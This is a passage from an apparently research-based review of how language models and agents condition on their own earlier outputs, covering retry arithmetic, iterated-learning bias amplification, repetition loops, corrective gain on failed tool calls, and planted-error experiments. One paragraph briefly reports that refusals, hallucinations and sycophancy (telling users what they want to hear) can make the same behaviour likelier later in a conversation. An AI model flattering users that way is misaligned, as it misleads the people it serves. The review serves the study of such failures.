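In a hypothetical ten-step task, an agent has a 5% chance of error at each step, rising to 15% once a failed attempt is in its context. The first attempt succeeds 60% of the time (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60) and each later attempt 20% of the time, so the chance of success within three attempts is 74%. If the harness cleared the context before each retry, every attempt would have a 60% chance, and the total would be 94%. Two attempts would then give an 84% chance, which is still higher than three attempts with the failures left in context.

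Yang recommends clearing the context before retrying. This always helps in the model because the model assumes that ε₁ is higher than ε₀, so only experiments can establish whether it helps real agents. Yang also gives a formula for the best number of steps per attempt when the total number of steps is limited, but the formula is wrong because its proof uses the chance of completing the steps instead of the chance of failing. In the model, shorter attempts are always better, because each is more likely to succeed and more of them fit within the limit.

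Yang tested the model against the results of Verdent, a commercial programming agent, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects. According to Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report*, the agent solved 76.1% of them on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If every attempt on every problem had an independent 76.1% chance of success, three attempts would solve 1 − 0.239³, or 98.6%. Yang's formula matches the actual 81.2% if p₁ is 11.3%. Assuming eight steps per attempt, that means an error rate of 3.4% per step at first and 23.9% after a failure, 7.1 times as high.

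The exact match is not evidence for the model, because Yang fitted two unknowns, p₀ and p₁, to two numbers. The ratio of 7.1 also depends on the assumption of eight steps per attempt. With one step it would be 3.7, and with very many steps it would approach 8.

A difference in difficulty between problems explains the same two numbers equally well. Suppose that the agent has no chance on 18.8% of the problems and a 93.7% chance on each of the others, and that failed attempts do no harm. It will then solve 76.1% on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. Yang's other data suggest that difficulty matters a great deal. USEagent and OpenHands, two agents that started every retry afresh, fell even further short of independence over five attempts:

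| Agent | First attempt | Within five attempts | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| USEagent | 33.2% | 49.5% | 86.7% |
| OpenHands | 26.8% | 44.1% | 79.0% |

Yang attributes these gaps to difficulty, which the restart model leaves out. Difficulty probably also explains much of the gap in Verdent's results, and perhaps all of it. Verdent allowed "up to three consecutive attempts on the same issue" but doesn't specify whether the agent could see its failed attempts when it tried again, so it isn't clear that contamination was possible.

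Totals like these can rule out the idea that every retry has the same independent chance of success as the first attempt, but not identify the cause. Identifying it requires comparing retries on the same problems with and without the failed attempt in the context.

### Iterated learning and the pull of the prior

The restart model covers success and failure but not what the text is about. For themes and styles, researchers have borrowed a theory from the study of human language. In iterated learning, each person in a chain learns from examples that the previous person produced and then produces examples for the next. Griffiths and Kalish, in *A Bayesian View of Language Evolution by Iterated Learning*, worked out where such a chain leads if everyone in it follows Bayes' rule:

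p(h | d) ∝ p(d | h) × p(h)

Here h is a hypothesis, such as a possible grammar, and d is the examples. The prior, p(h), is how likely the learner considers the hypothesis before seeing any examples, and the posterior, p(h | d), is how likely the learner considers it afterwards. Suppose all the learners share a prior and each picks a hypothesis at random in proportion to its posterior probability. Griffiths and Kalish proved that the chain then converges to the prior. The original examples lose their influence because only the first learner sees them, whereas every learner has the same prior.

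Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, apply this theory to language models that learn from their own earlier outputs, except that each learner adopts the most probable hypothesis instead of picking one at random. They argue that the chain then eventually puts all its probability on one hypothesis at a peak of the prior, so a slight initial preference becomes a certainty, and they call this amplification "guaranteed".

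Suppose a model favours formal over casual writing by 70 to 30. In each round it reads one sentence from the previous round, infers which style the writer intended, and continues in that style. Formal writers produce a formal-sounding sentence 60% of the time, and casual writers do so 40% of the time. The model scores each style by multiplying its initial preference for that style by the probability that such a writer would produce the sentence. Even after a casual-sounding sentence, the formal style scores 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 and the casual style 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. A model that always picks the higher-scoring style will therefore choose the formal style 100% of the time, up from its initial preference of 70%. A model that chooses in proportion to the scores will choose it 70% of the time in the long run.

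Now suppose that the sentences are clearer evidence of style, with 80% and 20% in place of 60% and 40%. After a casual-sounding sentence, the casual style is likelier, by 0.24 to 0.14. The model that always chooses the likelier style now chooses whichever style the last sentence sounded like, so in the long run it spends half its rounds in each style and loses its bias toward formal writing. "Guaranteed" is therefore too strong, because the outcome depends on how clearly the text passed on reveals the style that produced it.

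The experiments fit this more qualified version. Ren and colleagues showed a model a few examples, each listing which objects were present and whether a light came on. The model guessed a rule for which objects switch on the light and wrote new examples from the rule. In the next round, it received only the new examples. A rule could mark each of the five objects as on, off or undetermined, which gives 243 possible rules. Over the rounds, the model's probabilities concentrated on very few of them.

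The researchers created a bias by renaming one object "screen" and adding a sentence to the instructions about turning off the screen after the experiment. This raised the probability of rules that marked the screen as off. The bias generally grew faster when the hint was stronger. It grew to near certainty in five of six versions of the prompt when the examples were weak evidence, but less readily when they were strong evidence.

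They also tried checking each guessed rule against the eight original examples before passing anything on. With one version of GPT-3.5-Turbo, the final rules explained 4.8 of the eight examples without a check, 7.0 when the model did the checking, and 7.7 when a program that applied the rules correctly did. But the share of chains that marked the screen as off rose from 70% without a check to 80% with the program, and from 80% to 100% with a newer version of the model. The original examples were compatible with more than one status for the screen, so the program could not reject the biased rules. External feedback removes only the errors it can detect, so other biases can keep growing.

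In a separate experiment, a model repeatedly invented acronyms, using its own previous batch of 20 as examples. Ren and colleagues expected it to drift towards acronyms that are also common words. When 4 of the first 20 were common words (20%), the share rose to 94%, and when 10 were (50%), it rose to 96%. When they passed on only the uncommon ones, there was almost no drift, and the shares ended at 25% and 50%.

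### How far models follow the Bayesian theory

The theory predicts where a chain ends as well as its direction. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, used it to recover GPT-4's prior, running 100 chains of 12 rounds for each question. In one task, the model received a man's current age and predicted how long he would live. Software then picked a random age between one and the predicted lifespan and used it in the next prompt. They estimated that the chains settled after two rounds for lifespans and eleven for film earnings.

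In Zhu and Griffiths's coin experiment, the model saw the outcome of ten flips and predicted the number of heads in another hundred. Software used that prediction to simulate the next ten flips. Most chains drifted towards all heads or all tails, and Zhu and Griffiths interpreted this pattern as the model's prior about coins.

*Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) offers a simpler explanation. Suppose the model has no prior about coins and repeats the proportion it saw. After seven heads in ten flips, it predicts 70 heads in a hundred. The software then simulates ten flips of a coin with a 70% chance of heads. If eight come up heads, the next prediction is 80. The expected number of heads never changes, so the gain is exactly one. But once all ten flips come up heads, the model predicts 100 in a hundred and the chain can't leave that state. A chain that starts with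 seven heads has a 70% chance of ending at all heads and a 30% chance of ending at all tails.

An extreme end state is therefore weak evidence of amplification and may not show anything about what the model prefers. Cui and Yu recommend varying the starting point, because the end state of a chain converging to a prior should not depend on where it began. GPT-4o-mini's end states followed its starting points, as the simpler explanation implies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended up around half heads wherever it started. On the lifespan task, all six models converged to roughly the same distribution from every starting point, so a model can behave differently on different tasks. The same check is useful for attractors in chains of rewritten text.

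All these chains discard the original evidence. An agent that keeps its full transcript should behave differently if it is a good Bayesian, because its own guesses contain no new information. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, express this as the martingale property, which means that the model's prediction after reading its own output, averaged over everything it might write, equals its prediction before. For yes-or-no outcomes, a standard Bayesian predictor works exactly like Pólya's urn, where the prediction drifts within individual runs but its average across runs stays the same.

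Falck and colleagues tested this on models including GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. They gave the models 50 results from a simulated coin and let them generate more. Most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor over the next 25 results, but they fell outside it more often over 100. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, most models fell outside the expected range even on short runs. Falck and colleagues conclude that these models don't learn from context in a Bayesian way.

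That weakens Ren and colleagues' theoretical case, since *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) says their proof applies if in-context learning approximates Bayesian inference. It doesn't rule out amplification, and in some ways leaves more room for it. A perfect Bayesian with its evidence still in the context wouldn't become more confident on average by rereading its own guesses, but a model that treats those guesses as fresh evidence could. *Martingale Score* (2025) reports a pattern of this kind in written reasoning, where models' initial beliefs consistently predicted how those beliefs changed. In its main illustration, a model moves further with each step in the direction it already leaned.

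Researchers have also tested the prediction by retraining models on their own outputs, a different loop from feedback through the prompt. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) covers a broader set of traits than earlier work and models of up to 70 billion parameters. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect, so the finding in the title counts against steady amplification, at least for retraining.

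### A proof of unbounded growth

In the models so far, growth eventually stops because a probability can't exceed 100%. Ando (2025), in *When Your Own Output Becomes Your Training Data*, argues for something much stronger, that an agent fed its own outputs will grow in complexity without limit once it crosses a certain threshold. The loop takes random noise and the current context C(t), turns them into an output m(t), and uses the output to update the context. Ω(m) is a measure of how much information an output contains, and ‖C‖ is the size of the context. The theorem has two main assumptions:

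- **Informative outputs.** There is a threshold Γ such that whenever ‖C‖ is above Γ, every output has Ω(m) above Γ.
- **Lasting additions.** Every update increases the size of the context by at least δ × Ω(m), where δ is a fixed positive number.

Once the context is larger than Γ, each round adds at least δΓ, so after k further rounds the context has grown by at least kδΓ, which increases without limit as k increases. With Γ = 10 and δ = 0.5, for example, the context grows by at least 5 units per round, or at least 500 in a hundred rounds. This proof assumes that the context exceeds Γ at some point.

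The reasoning is valid, but the conclusion is almost the same as the assumptions. Anything that gains at least a fixed amount in every round and never loses any will grow without limit, including a file to which a program adds the word "hello" every second. The theorem would be important only if we had good reason to think that real agents meet its assumptions and that ‖C‖ measures something like ability.

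Ando's main example of Ω is compression gain, the number of bits that a standard compression method saves on a text. Repetitive text compresses best, so an agent that writes the same sentence a thousand times would score far higher than one that writes a dense and varied text of the same length. Ando also argues that every non-empty text scores at least one, but this can't be right, because no lossless method can shorten every text. There are too few shorter texts to give each original its own compressed version.

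The assumption that additions to the context last can't hold for a fixed model with a finite context. Once a window of W tokens is full, the harness has to remove a token for each one it adds, so ‖C‖ never exceeds W. Ando concedes this in a lemma and a remark, which restrict the theorem to the limit of an infinitely large window. With a finite window, the context grows until the window is full, loses its oldest part, and grows again.

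Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, reach a similar limit using Markov chains. A Markov chain is a process that moves among states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. For a fixed model, the state is the text in its window, and the number of possible texts is finite. With a vocabulary of two tokens and a window of three, there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 possible texts. Zekri and colleagues prove that such a chain has exactly one stationary distribution, a set of long-run probabilities for the states that doesn't depend on the initial prompt. This is compatible with another of Ando's theorems, that a loop with random sampling never settles on one fixed context, because the text can keep changing while the long-run probabilities of different texts stay the same.

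In principle, the starting prompt eventually stops affecting any such loop, but this can take far too long to matter in practice. Zekri and colleagues found that a small model trained on zeros and ones reached its stationary distribution after 300 steps at temperature 1, the usual amount of randomness in choosing tokens. It took 30 steps at temperature 2, and at 0.2 it had not converged after a million. They estimate that GPT-3 has about 10^9632 possible transitions, so their bound on convergence time is too large to guarantee convergence in any run a computer could finish. A loop could therefore stay on one theme for its entire run and still be consistent with the theorem.

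Ando's experiment measures only the length of the context. A Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters received its own output for ten rounds. With random sampling, the context grew by about 22 tokens per round and reached 218 tokens. Without random sampling, it levelled off at 9 tokens. At 22 tokens per round, the model's window of roughly 8,000 tokens would fill in fewer than 400 rounds.

Ando concludes that turning off randomness could be a kill switch for runaway loops. This would be risky advice for agents, because the ReAct agents that got stuck repeating failed commands were already running without randomness. Each repeated command also made the transcript longer.

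A harness can store more text than fits in the model's window by saving notes to a file, which can grow until the disk is full. The agent then has more possible states than the window alone, so the result from Zekri and colleagues no longer applies directly. But the model can still read only one window of text at a time, so whether a longer file makes the agent more capable depends on which notes the harness loads and whether they are correct.

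## Measurements of how text in the context raises its own probability

Researchers test whether one copy of a command makes the next more likely by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to the command with and without an earlier copy in the context. They read both probabilities directly from the model, without generating any text.

### Induction heads

The simplest reason for a difference is copying. Most language models are transformers, whose attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) describes one type, the induction head. If token B came after token A earlier in the context, an induction head makes B more likely to follow the next time A appears.

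The simplest induction mechanism needs two attention heads in different layers. Suppose the context is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". The head in the earlier layer adds to each token some information about the token before it, so "sat" carries the information that it came after "cat". At the second "cat", the induction head in the later layer attends to "sat" because it came after "cat", and raises its probability. If the model then writes "sat", the same process raises the probability of "on", then of each later token in the sentence. This works for any tokens, including random ones and those in a mistyped command.

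When Olsson and colleagues switched off induction heads in small models, the models made much less use of the context in their predictions. For large models, they have only correlational evidence that these heads account for most of the use of context. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) applies the switching-off test to models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on predicting made-up sequences of tokens. Without induction heads, the two smaller models did no better than chance, and the largest did much worse than before but still beat chance. Switching off an equal number of other heads made little difference.

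### Sentences that reinforce themselves

*Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) measured the repetition of whole sentences in a 750-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia articles. With greedy decoding, the model continued a passage about the Moon by writing the same sentence about a crater again and again. Only about 0.02% of sentences in the human-written articles repeat the one before.

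They then took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 made of random words, and gave the model each sentence repeated 100 times in a row. They compared each token's probability in the later copies with its probability in the first. With "I love oranges", for example, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of tokens. The average probability rose with each further copy until it levelled off.

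Xu and colleagues also sorted the Wikipedia sentences into five groups by their initial probability. The more likely a group was at first, the higher its probability climbed. Greedy decoding produces likely sentences, so it produces the ones a model most easily gets stuck repeating.

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, found the same effect in every model they tested from two families, OPT (125 million to 30 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 to 65 billion). When they repeated "Answer is A", the probability that LLaMA-7B would write "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. To find the smallest unit that reinforces itself, they kept only two tokens of a sentence the same and replaced the rest with new random tokens in each copy. Within several repeats, the probability of the second token rose from about 0 to 0.4 if the two were adjacent,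 and to about 0.2 if other tokens separated them, however far apart they were.

They argue that training rewards this behaviour. In 5.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia text, the more often a word had already occurred in a passage, the more likely it was to occur again. A model has to learn this pattern to predict such text well. The pattern is often useful, too, because it helps a model answer a multiple-choice question with a letter after seeing a few others answered that way.

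These experiments meet the test for amplification, but nothing in the context discouraged the repetition, whereas an agent's context usually includes an error message after a failed command.

### Corrective gain

Gumaan measured whether the error message wins. The quantity is called corrective gain, and it compares the probability of a failed action before and after the harness records the failure:

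G = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C ⊕ (a, o))

Here a is the failed action, C is the context before the attempt, o is the error message, and π(a | C) is the probability that the model writes a in context C. G is positive if the record makes the model less likely to repeat the action, as intended, and negative if it makes repetition more likely.

The measurements are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A rise of one nat in log-probability multiplies the probability by e, or about 2.72, and a rise of two nats multiplies it by about 7.4.

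The main test used a simulated office with twelve tools for tasks such as finding contacts and creating calendar events. Gumaan broke correct tool calls by fixed rules, for example by changing the tool name find_contact to find_contacts, leaving out an argument, or writing a date in the wrong format. Every model therefore faced the same failed calls. The six models were instruction-tuned (trained to follow requests) and had between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters.

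Corrective gain was negative for all six. On average, recording the failure raised the log-probability of the failed call by 17.4 nats, or about 1.03 nats per token. This is a factor of 2.8 in the probability of each token. Gumaan describes it as a factor in the odds, which is nearly equivalent only when the token is unlikely.

Small changes in the probability of each token can greatly change the probability of a whole call. If the record raises the probability of each token in a 17-token call from 0.30 to 0.84, the probability of the whole call rises from about one in 800 million to about one in 20. The call is then millions of times more likely, but still improbable as the next step.

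For this reason, Gumaan also reports two measures that are easier to interpret. The failed call's share of the combined probability of four calls (itself, the correct call and two other wrong calls) rose from 0.06 to 0.54. The share of test items on which greedy decoding would reproduce the failed call exactly rose from 0% to 19%.

Gain in a loop differs from corrective gain because it also depends on how likely the call was initially and on how long each copy stays in the context.

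### Copying or misreading?

A model might repeat a failed call because it copies the text, or because it misunderstands the error message. To separate these explanations, Gumaan followed the same call with different result messages: a failure message, a success message, or a neutral one that acknowledged the call without any verdict. This splits the effect into two parts:

- **The copying term** is the change in the call's log-probability when the transcript contains the call and a neutral message, compared with no attempt at all.
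- **The meaning term** is the further change when a failure message replaces the neutral one.

The two add up to −G. For SmolLM2-135M, the smallest model, the call and a neutral message raised the log-probability by 21.7 nats, and the failure message added 2.2, for a total of 23.9. A model that took the failure message into account should have a clearly negative meaning term. All six had a positive one:

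| Model | G per token | Copying term | Meaning term | Failed call's share among four, before and after | Exact repeats after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −1.21 | 21.7 | 2.2 | 0.14 → 0.88 | 43% |
| SmolLM2-360M | −0.93 | 16.1 | 2.5 | 0.12 → 0.75 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −0.94 | 9.9 | 4.0 | 0.01 → 0.60 | 3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | −1.47 | 18.3 | 2.8 | 0.01 → 0.30 | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.92 | 9.4 | 3.3 | 0.01 → 0.25 | 0% |
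| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.71 | 11.7 | 2.2 | 0.05 → 0.48 | 27% |

Copying accounts for 83% of the average effect. The error message may have added to it because it often names the tool and the argument again. Nearly all the exact repeats came from the three SmolLM2 models, so the average of 19% doesn't describe a typical small model.

Further checks also suggest that the text of the call is the cause. Neither shortening the error message nor adding a hint about the right argument made a measurable difference. Quoting the failed call inside the error message made a repeat 0.7 nats more likely. Replacing the failed call in the transcript with a different wrong call, which also failed, made the original call 13.7 nats less likely. The replacement shared most of its tokens with the original, so this figure probably understates how much the exact text matters.

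Recording the failure also raised the log-probability of the correct call, by 4.3 nats on average, because the correct call resembles the failed one. But the log-probability of the failed call rose by about 13 nats more than that.

In SmolLM2-135M and Qwen2.5-0.5B, the first recorded failure raised the call's log-probability by about 19 nats on average, the second by another 3.3, and the third by 0.7. The simple model of a stock phrase predicts this saturation.

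Gumaan then tested three of the models on short Python programs, each with one deliberate bug, using real output from the Python interpreter. Corrective gain was again about −1 nat per token. The meaning term was slightly negative, so the interpreter's message made the models less likely to produce the faulty program, but the copying effect was much stronger.

### Likely and unlikely mistakes

All the failed actions in these tests came from fixed rules, and few were ones the models were likely to have written themselves, whereas a real agent's failed actions usually are. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (Gumaan, 2026) tested whether this difference matters in Connect Four, Othello and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, using eight models, again with at most 1.7 billion parameters each.

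When the moves were corrupted by a rule or picked at random, the result was similar but less consistent. Corrective gain averaged −1.38 nats per token. It was clearly negative for four models, not clearly different from zero for three, and positive for Llama-3.2-1B. The effect was strong for illegal moves but uncertain for legal moves that lost the game.

The result reversed for mistakes the models were likely to make themselves. Gumaan took failing moves from each model's own top three choices, and recording the failure made these moves less likely, by 1.34 nats per token. The difference depends on how probable the move was beforehand:

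| Probability before the attempt | Greedy decoding picks the move before the failure | Greedy decoding picks it after the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 0% | 22% |
| Above 30% | 91% | 38% |

The record shifts every move's probability towards a middle value. A five-nat gap between two moves in log-probability per token shrank to about 0.9 nats. Any change to the context would narrow the gap somewhat, but when the harness described the failure without including the move, a five-nat gap shrank only to about 3.8 nats, so most of the narrowing comes from the text of the move.

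For agents, the tool-calling results therefore show that a failed action in the transcript can lead a model to write something it would otherwise have avoided. They don't show that the record increases the mistakes a model already tends to make, and the games suggest that it reduces them, at least for the first failure. In the tool-calling study, too, an agent choosing its own calls repeated its failures more often when the harness deleted them from the transcript. The ReAct agents that kept repeating a command had also chosen it themselves, so they may have repeated it despite the record.

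Unlikely actions can still enter a transcript, because random sampling occasionally selects one and a user or another agent can supply one. The model can then repeat the action by copying it, even if it would not have chosen it on its merits.

These findings seem to conflict with those of Xu and colleagues, who found the strongest reinforcement in likely sentences. In both studies, though, text that started out more likely also tended to end up more likely. The sentences' probabilities had room to rise, whereas the probability of a move that starts at 90% can easily fall. The kind of training also matters. Xu and colleagues used a model trained only to predict text, while the game models had received further training.

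Gumaan traced the effect of that further training in OLMo 2 1B, a model whose developers published a version from each training stage. In the base version, trained only to predict text, corrective gain was −0.52 nats per token. Training on example answers changed it little. Preference tuning, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers, brought it to −0.12, which is not clearly different from zero. The copying term fell from 0.49 to −0.23. This suggests that copying comes from the original training and later training can remove much of it, though the evidence comes from one small model.

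### Does the effect shrink in larger models?

In the tool-calling test, Gumaan reports that corrective gain becomes milder with size within a model family, and that this happens because larger models copy less, not because they make better use of the error message. SmolLM2 is the only family in the test with more than one size, so the trend is based on three models. In the games, SmolLM2 and Qwen3 showed the same pattern. Qwen2.5, if anything, showed the reverse, going from −0.05 nats per token at 0.5 billion parameters to −0.87 at 1.5 billion, with wide margins of error.

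A line fitted to the six tool-calling models reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters. Gumaan reports this estimate but argues against relying on it, because the crossing point ranges from 20 to 79 billion when one model at a time is left out. A planned test on a 7-billion-parameter model was not run for lack of computing power.

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, had Google's Gemma 2 models choose among ten buttons with different average rewards. The context listed earlier presses and their rewards, with one press repeated up to 100 times. The 2-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, and more repeats made it more certain. The 27-billion-parameter model chose that button 14% of the time, close to the 10% expected by chance, and more repeats made it less certain. It mostly chose the button with the best reward so far,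 which left many buttons untried.

By contrast, Yan and colleagues found that reinforcement grew with model size in OPT and LLaMA. The tasks probably explain the difference. A context that repeats "Answer is A" contains nothing to favor a different continuation, and a larger model is better at continuing the pattern. The button histories include rewards, which a larger model can use instead of copying. If this is right, large models can still copy, and could do so when the context contains little other guidance.

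Agents built on mid-sized models also show signs of copying. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examined attention weights, which indicate how much each earlier token contributes to the current one. When an agent wrote the tenth token of a reply, for example, it gave unusual weight to tokens near the tenth position in its earlier replies. As the conversation grew, the share of attention on its own replies increased, while the share on the user's messages stayed about the same. Agents using Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B also scored about ten points higher on average across eight tasks when they received only the last six rounds instead of the full history. However, attention to earlier text doesn't prove copying, and shortening the history removes many things besides the model's own replies.

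Copying exact text can't explain every case of repetition. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) reports that a refusal, a hallucination or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) sometimes makes the same behaviour more likely later in a conversation. Two hallucinations may have no wording in common. Olsson and colleagues suggest that in large models, heads like these may also match tokens that are similar but not identical. If so, a model could continue a pattern of behaviour much as it continues a sentence.

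## Experiments that plant errors in a model's own history

If a model can continue a pattern of behaviour as well as a string of words, its past mistakes could lead to new mistakes that look nothing like them. Researchers can test this by writing false answers into a model's history and counting how often its next answer is wrong. Sinha and colleagues ran this test with their running-total task, in which every reply is clearly right or wrong.

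### A running sum with a false history

The model receives a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In the simplest version, the user sends one word per turn, and the model adds that word's number to a running total and replies with the result. The task requires no outside knowledge or planning, because the user supplies the numbers and the order. When tested on each step separately, the models looked up numbers and added pairs of numbers almost perfectly, so most of the difficulty comes from keeping the total up to date.

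A reply counts as correct if it adds the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Without this rule, one mistake would make nearly every later answer wrong, and these carried-over errors would look like a rising rate of new mistakes.

Accuracy per turn still fell as the task went on, which could be due to self-conditioning or to the growing length of the context. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's replies with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at a fixed later turn. If accuracy is lower at turn 100 than at turn 1 even with an error-free history, that drop is due to length, and any further drop as the share of planted errors rises is due to the errors.

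Here is an invented example with five values from their prompt:

| Turn | Word | Value | Correct history | Corrupted history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alarm | 88 | 88 | 88 |
| 2 | coach | −31 | 57 | 59 (wrong) |
| 3 | could | 25 | 82 | 84 |
| 4 | brain | −45 | 37 | 31 (wrong) |
| 5 | fault | −19 | correct reply: 18 | correct reply: 12 |

The two histories are equally long, and 31 − 19 is no harder than 37 − 19, so if a model fails turn 5 more often with the corrupted history, the planted errors are the likely cause. Copying an old total can't explain the difference by itself, because an old total would be wrong in both columns.

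### Larger models still self-condition

With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level in the smaller models and improved with size. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect, but their accuracy also fell steadily as the share of planted errors rose. Larger size therefore largely prevented the decline over 100 turns with an error-free history, but it did not prevent self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues state at one point that self-conditioning increases with size. That is harder to judge, because a model that starts near 100% has further to fall.

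An experiment like this measures only half of the loop, because the researchers choose the errors. In a real run, the model's own errors become its history. Suppose that a model errs 2% of the time after a flawless history, and that its error rate rises by s percentage points for each percentage point of errors in the history. The two rates then match at

r = 0.02 / (1 − s)

The error rate settles at 4% if s is 0.5 and at 20% if s is 0.9. If s is 1 or more, the rate climbs until it saturates. Here s acts as the gain, so a model can self-condition without runaway errors as long as s is below 1. The formula assumes that only the share of errors matters, not how recent they are.

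A planted error can also persist without causing new ones. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, process a ledger of 400 records. For each record, the model wrote a counter, copied a code and added two numbers, or flagged the code if it had appeared before. Left alone, the model made no counter errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then planted a counter that was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the counter was still 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later. Under Sinha and colleagues' rule, these later replies would count as correct, because each one adds 1 to the last. The error stayed the same size, which amounts to a gain of one. When Serval put the true count before every message, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps.

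The ledger results also support the other explanation, length. The rate of first errors in recognising duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first 200 steps to 1.1% afterwards. Some of this rise is due to the design, since codes can repeat after a 300-step gap only late in the run. But false alarms on new codes also rose, from 1 in 3,860 to 39 in 3,740. When Serval counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind in the history, the rate still rose, though this comparison rests on five late errors on each of two machines. Duplicate errors were much rarer in the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, which fits the finding that larger models handle length better.

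Text that contains no errors can also cause failures. When Serval inserted a block of irrelevant prose and codes before each record, the counter failed in all 20 runs. An agent's context is usually full of material it doesn't need for the current step, so irrelevant text could also explain a rising error rate in an agent.

### Why thinking might help

Developers train thinking models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, to write out their reasoning before replying. Sinha and colleagues found that Qwen3 models with thinking enabled didn't self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same whatever the share of planted errors, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Gemma 3 models that reasoned step by step through ordinary chain-of-thought prompting still got worse as errors increased.

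Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons:

- **Training.** Reinforcement learning may make a model less inclined to produce the likeliest continuation of its context and more inclined to get the task right.
- **Missing thoughts.** The harness deletes the model's earlier thoughts and keeps only the answers, so the model may work on each turn more independently.

Changing the training and the removal of old reasoning one at a time would separate their effects. If a thinking model began to self-condition once its old, faulty thoughts stayed in the context, their removal must have been protecting it. If a model without this training stopped self-conditioning once its old reasoning was removed, the training would be unnecessary for preventing the effect. Sinha and colleagues tried the second test, but the Gemma models stopped reasoning altogether when their history showed only answers.

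*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) encountered the same problem with agents that saw only their earlier commands in plain text. In the usual chat format, Qwen3-8B continued to reason, and writing new thoughts affected its performance more than keeping old ones in the context did. Keeping old thoughts also shortened the new ones, from about 8,300 characters per turn to 3,600. Any test that leaves faulty thoughts in the context would have to account for this, because the model might do worse just from thinking less.

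It is also unclear how the Qwen3 models avoided the errors. Sinha and colleagues read the models' thoughts and found no references to earlier answers. A model that ignored its earlier answers would have to add up all the values again, and in the example above it would reach the true total, 18, which the scoring rule counts as wrong after the corrupted history. Perhaps the models used the last total without mentioning it. Or perhaps this test compared replies with the true total, in which case it would have penalised non-thinking models for correctly adding to a wrong number.

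### Thinking models on harder problems

Thinking models do worse when the planted error is a whole faulty solution to a hard problem. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models one or two wrong solutions and told them to check each before writing their own. The table shows accuracy on 60 competition mathematics problems, averaged from their results on four tests:

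| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 94% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 83% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60% | 47% | 45% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51% | 18% | 21% |
| Qwen3-32B | 51% | 36% | 37% |
| Qwen3-8B | 40% | 27% | 24% |

Errors planted in the running sum had not affected the Qwen3 models, but with these drafts in context the models lost about a quarter or more of their accuracy. Reinforcement learning is therefore not enough to protect a model from errors in its context. The result fits the missing-thoughts explanation better, since these drafts contained reasoning and the planted totals did not. But the prompt also required the models to examine the drafts, and the problems were much harder, so either difference could explain the drop.

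GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost only one to three points, which suggests that the strongest models of 2025 were fairly robust. Cheng and colleagues tested these two models only on mathematics, where Gemini's score was nearly perfect. The researchers also chose problems that the best open models solved only some of the time, so the losses on ordinary questions are probably smaller.

Telling the models that the draft was wrong didn't remove the effect. To see what models carried over from the draft, Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. They represented each solution as a tree of operations and measured how similar two solutions were by the number of edits needed to turn one tree into the other. Models that had seen a wrong draft wrote solutions closer to it than models that hadn't. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 78% to 43%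 with one wrong draft and to 25% with two.

The drafts came from a few of the stronger models, so this part of the study tests exposure to faulty text in general. Cheng and colleagues also ran a loop in which each new prompt included GPT-OSS-20B's own previous solution. The model's accuracy declined over the rounds, while a majority vote among its independent attempts improved with more attempts.

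In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) presented wrong answers as the model's own. The history showed the same question several times, each time with the same wrong answer from the assistant, and then the user asked the question again. On 43 problems about shapes, this lowered accuracy by an average of 37% across GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (limited to 2,048 thinking tokens). For three small open models on multiple-choice tests, accuracy fell by 10–42% after one planted answer and by 24–62% after five.

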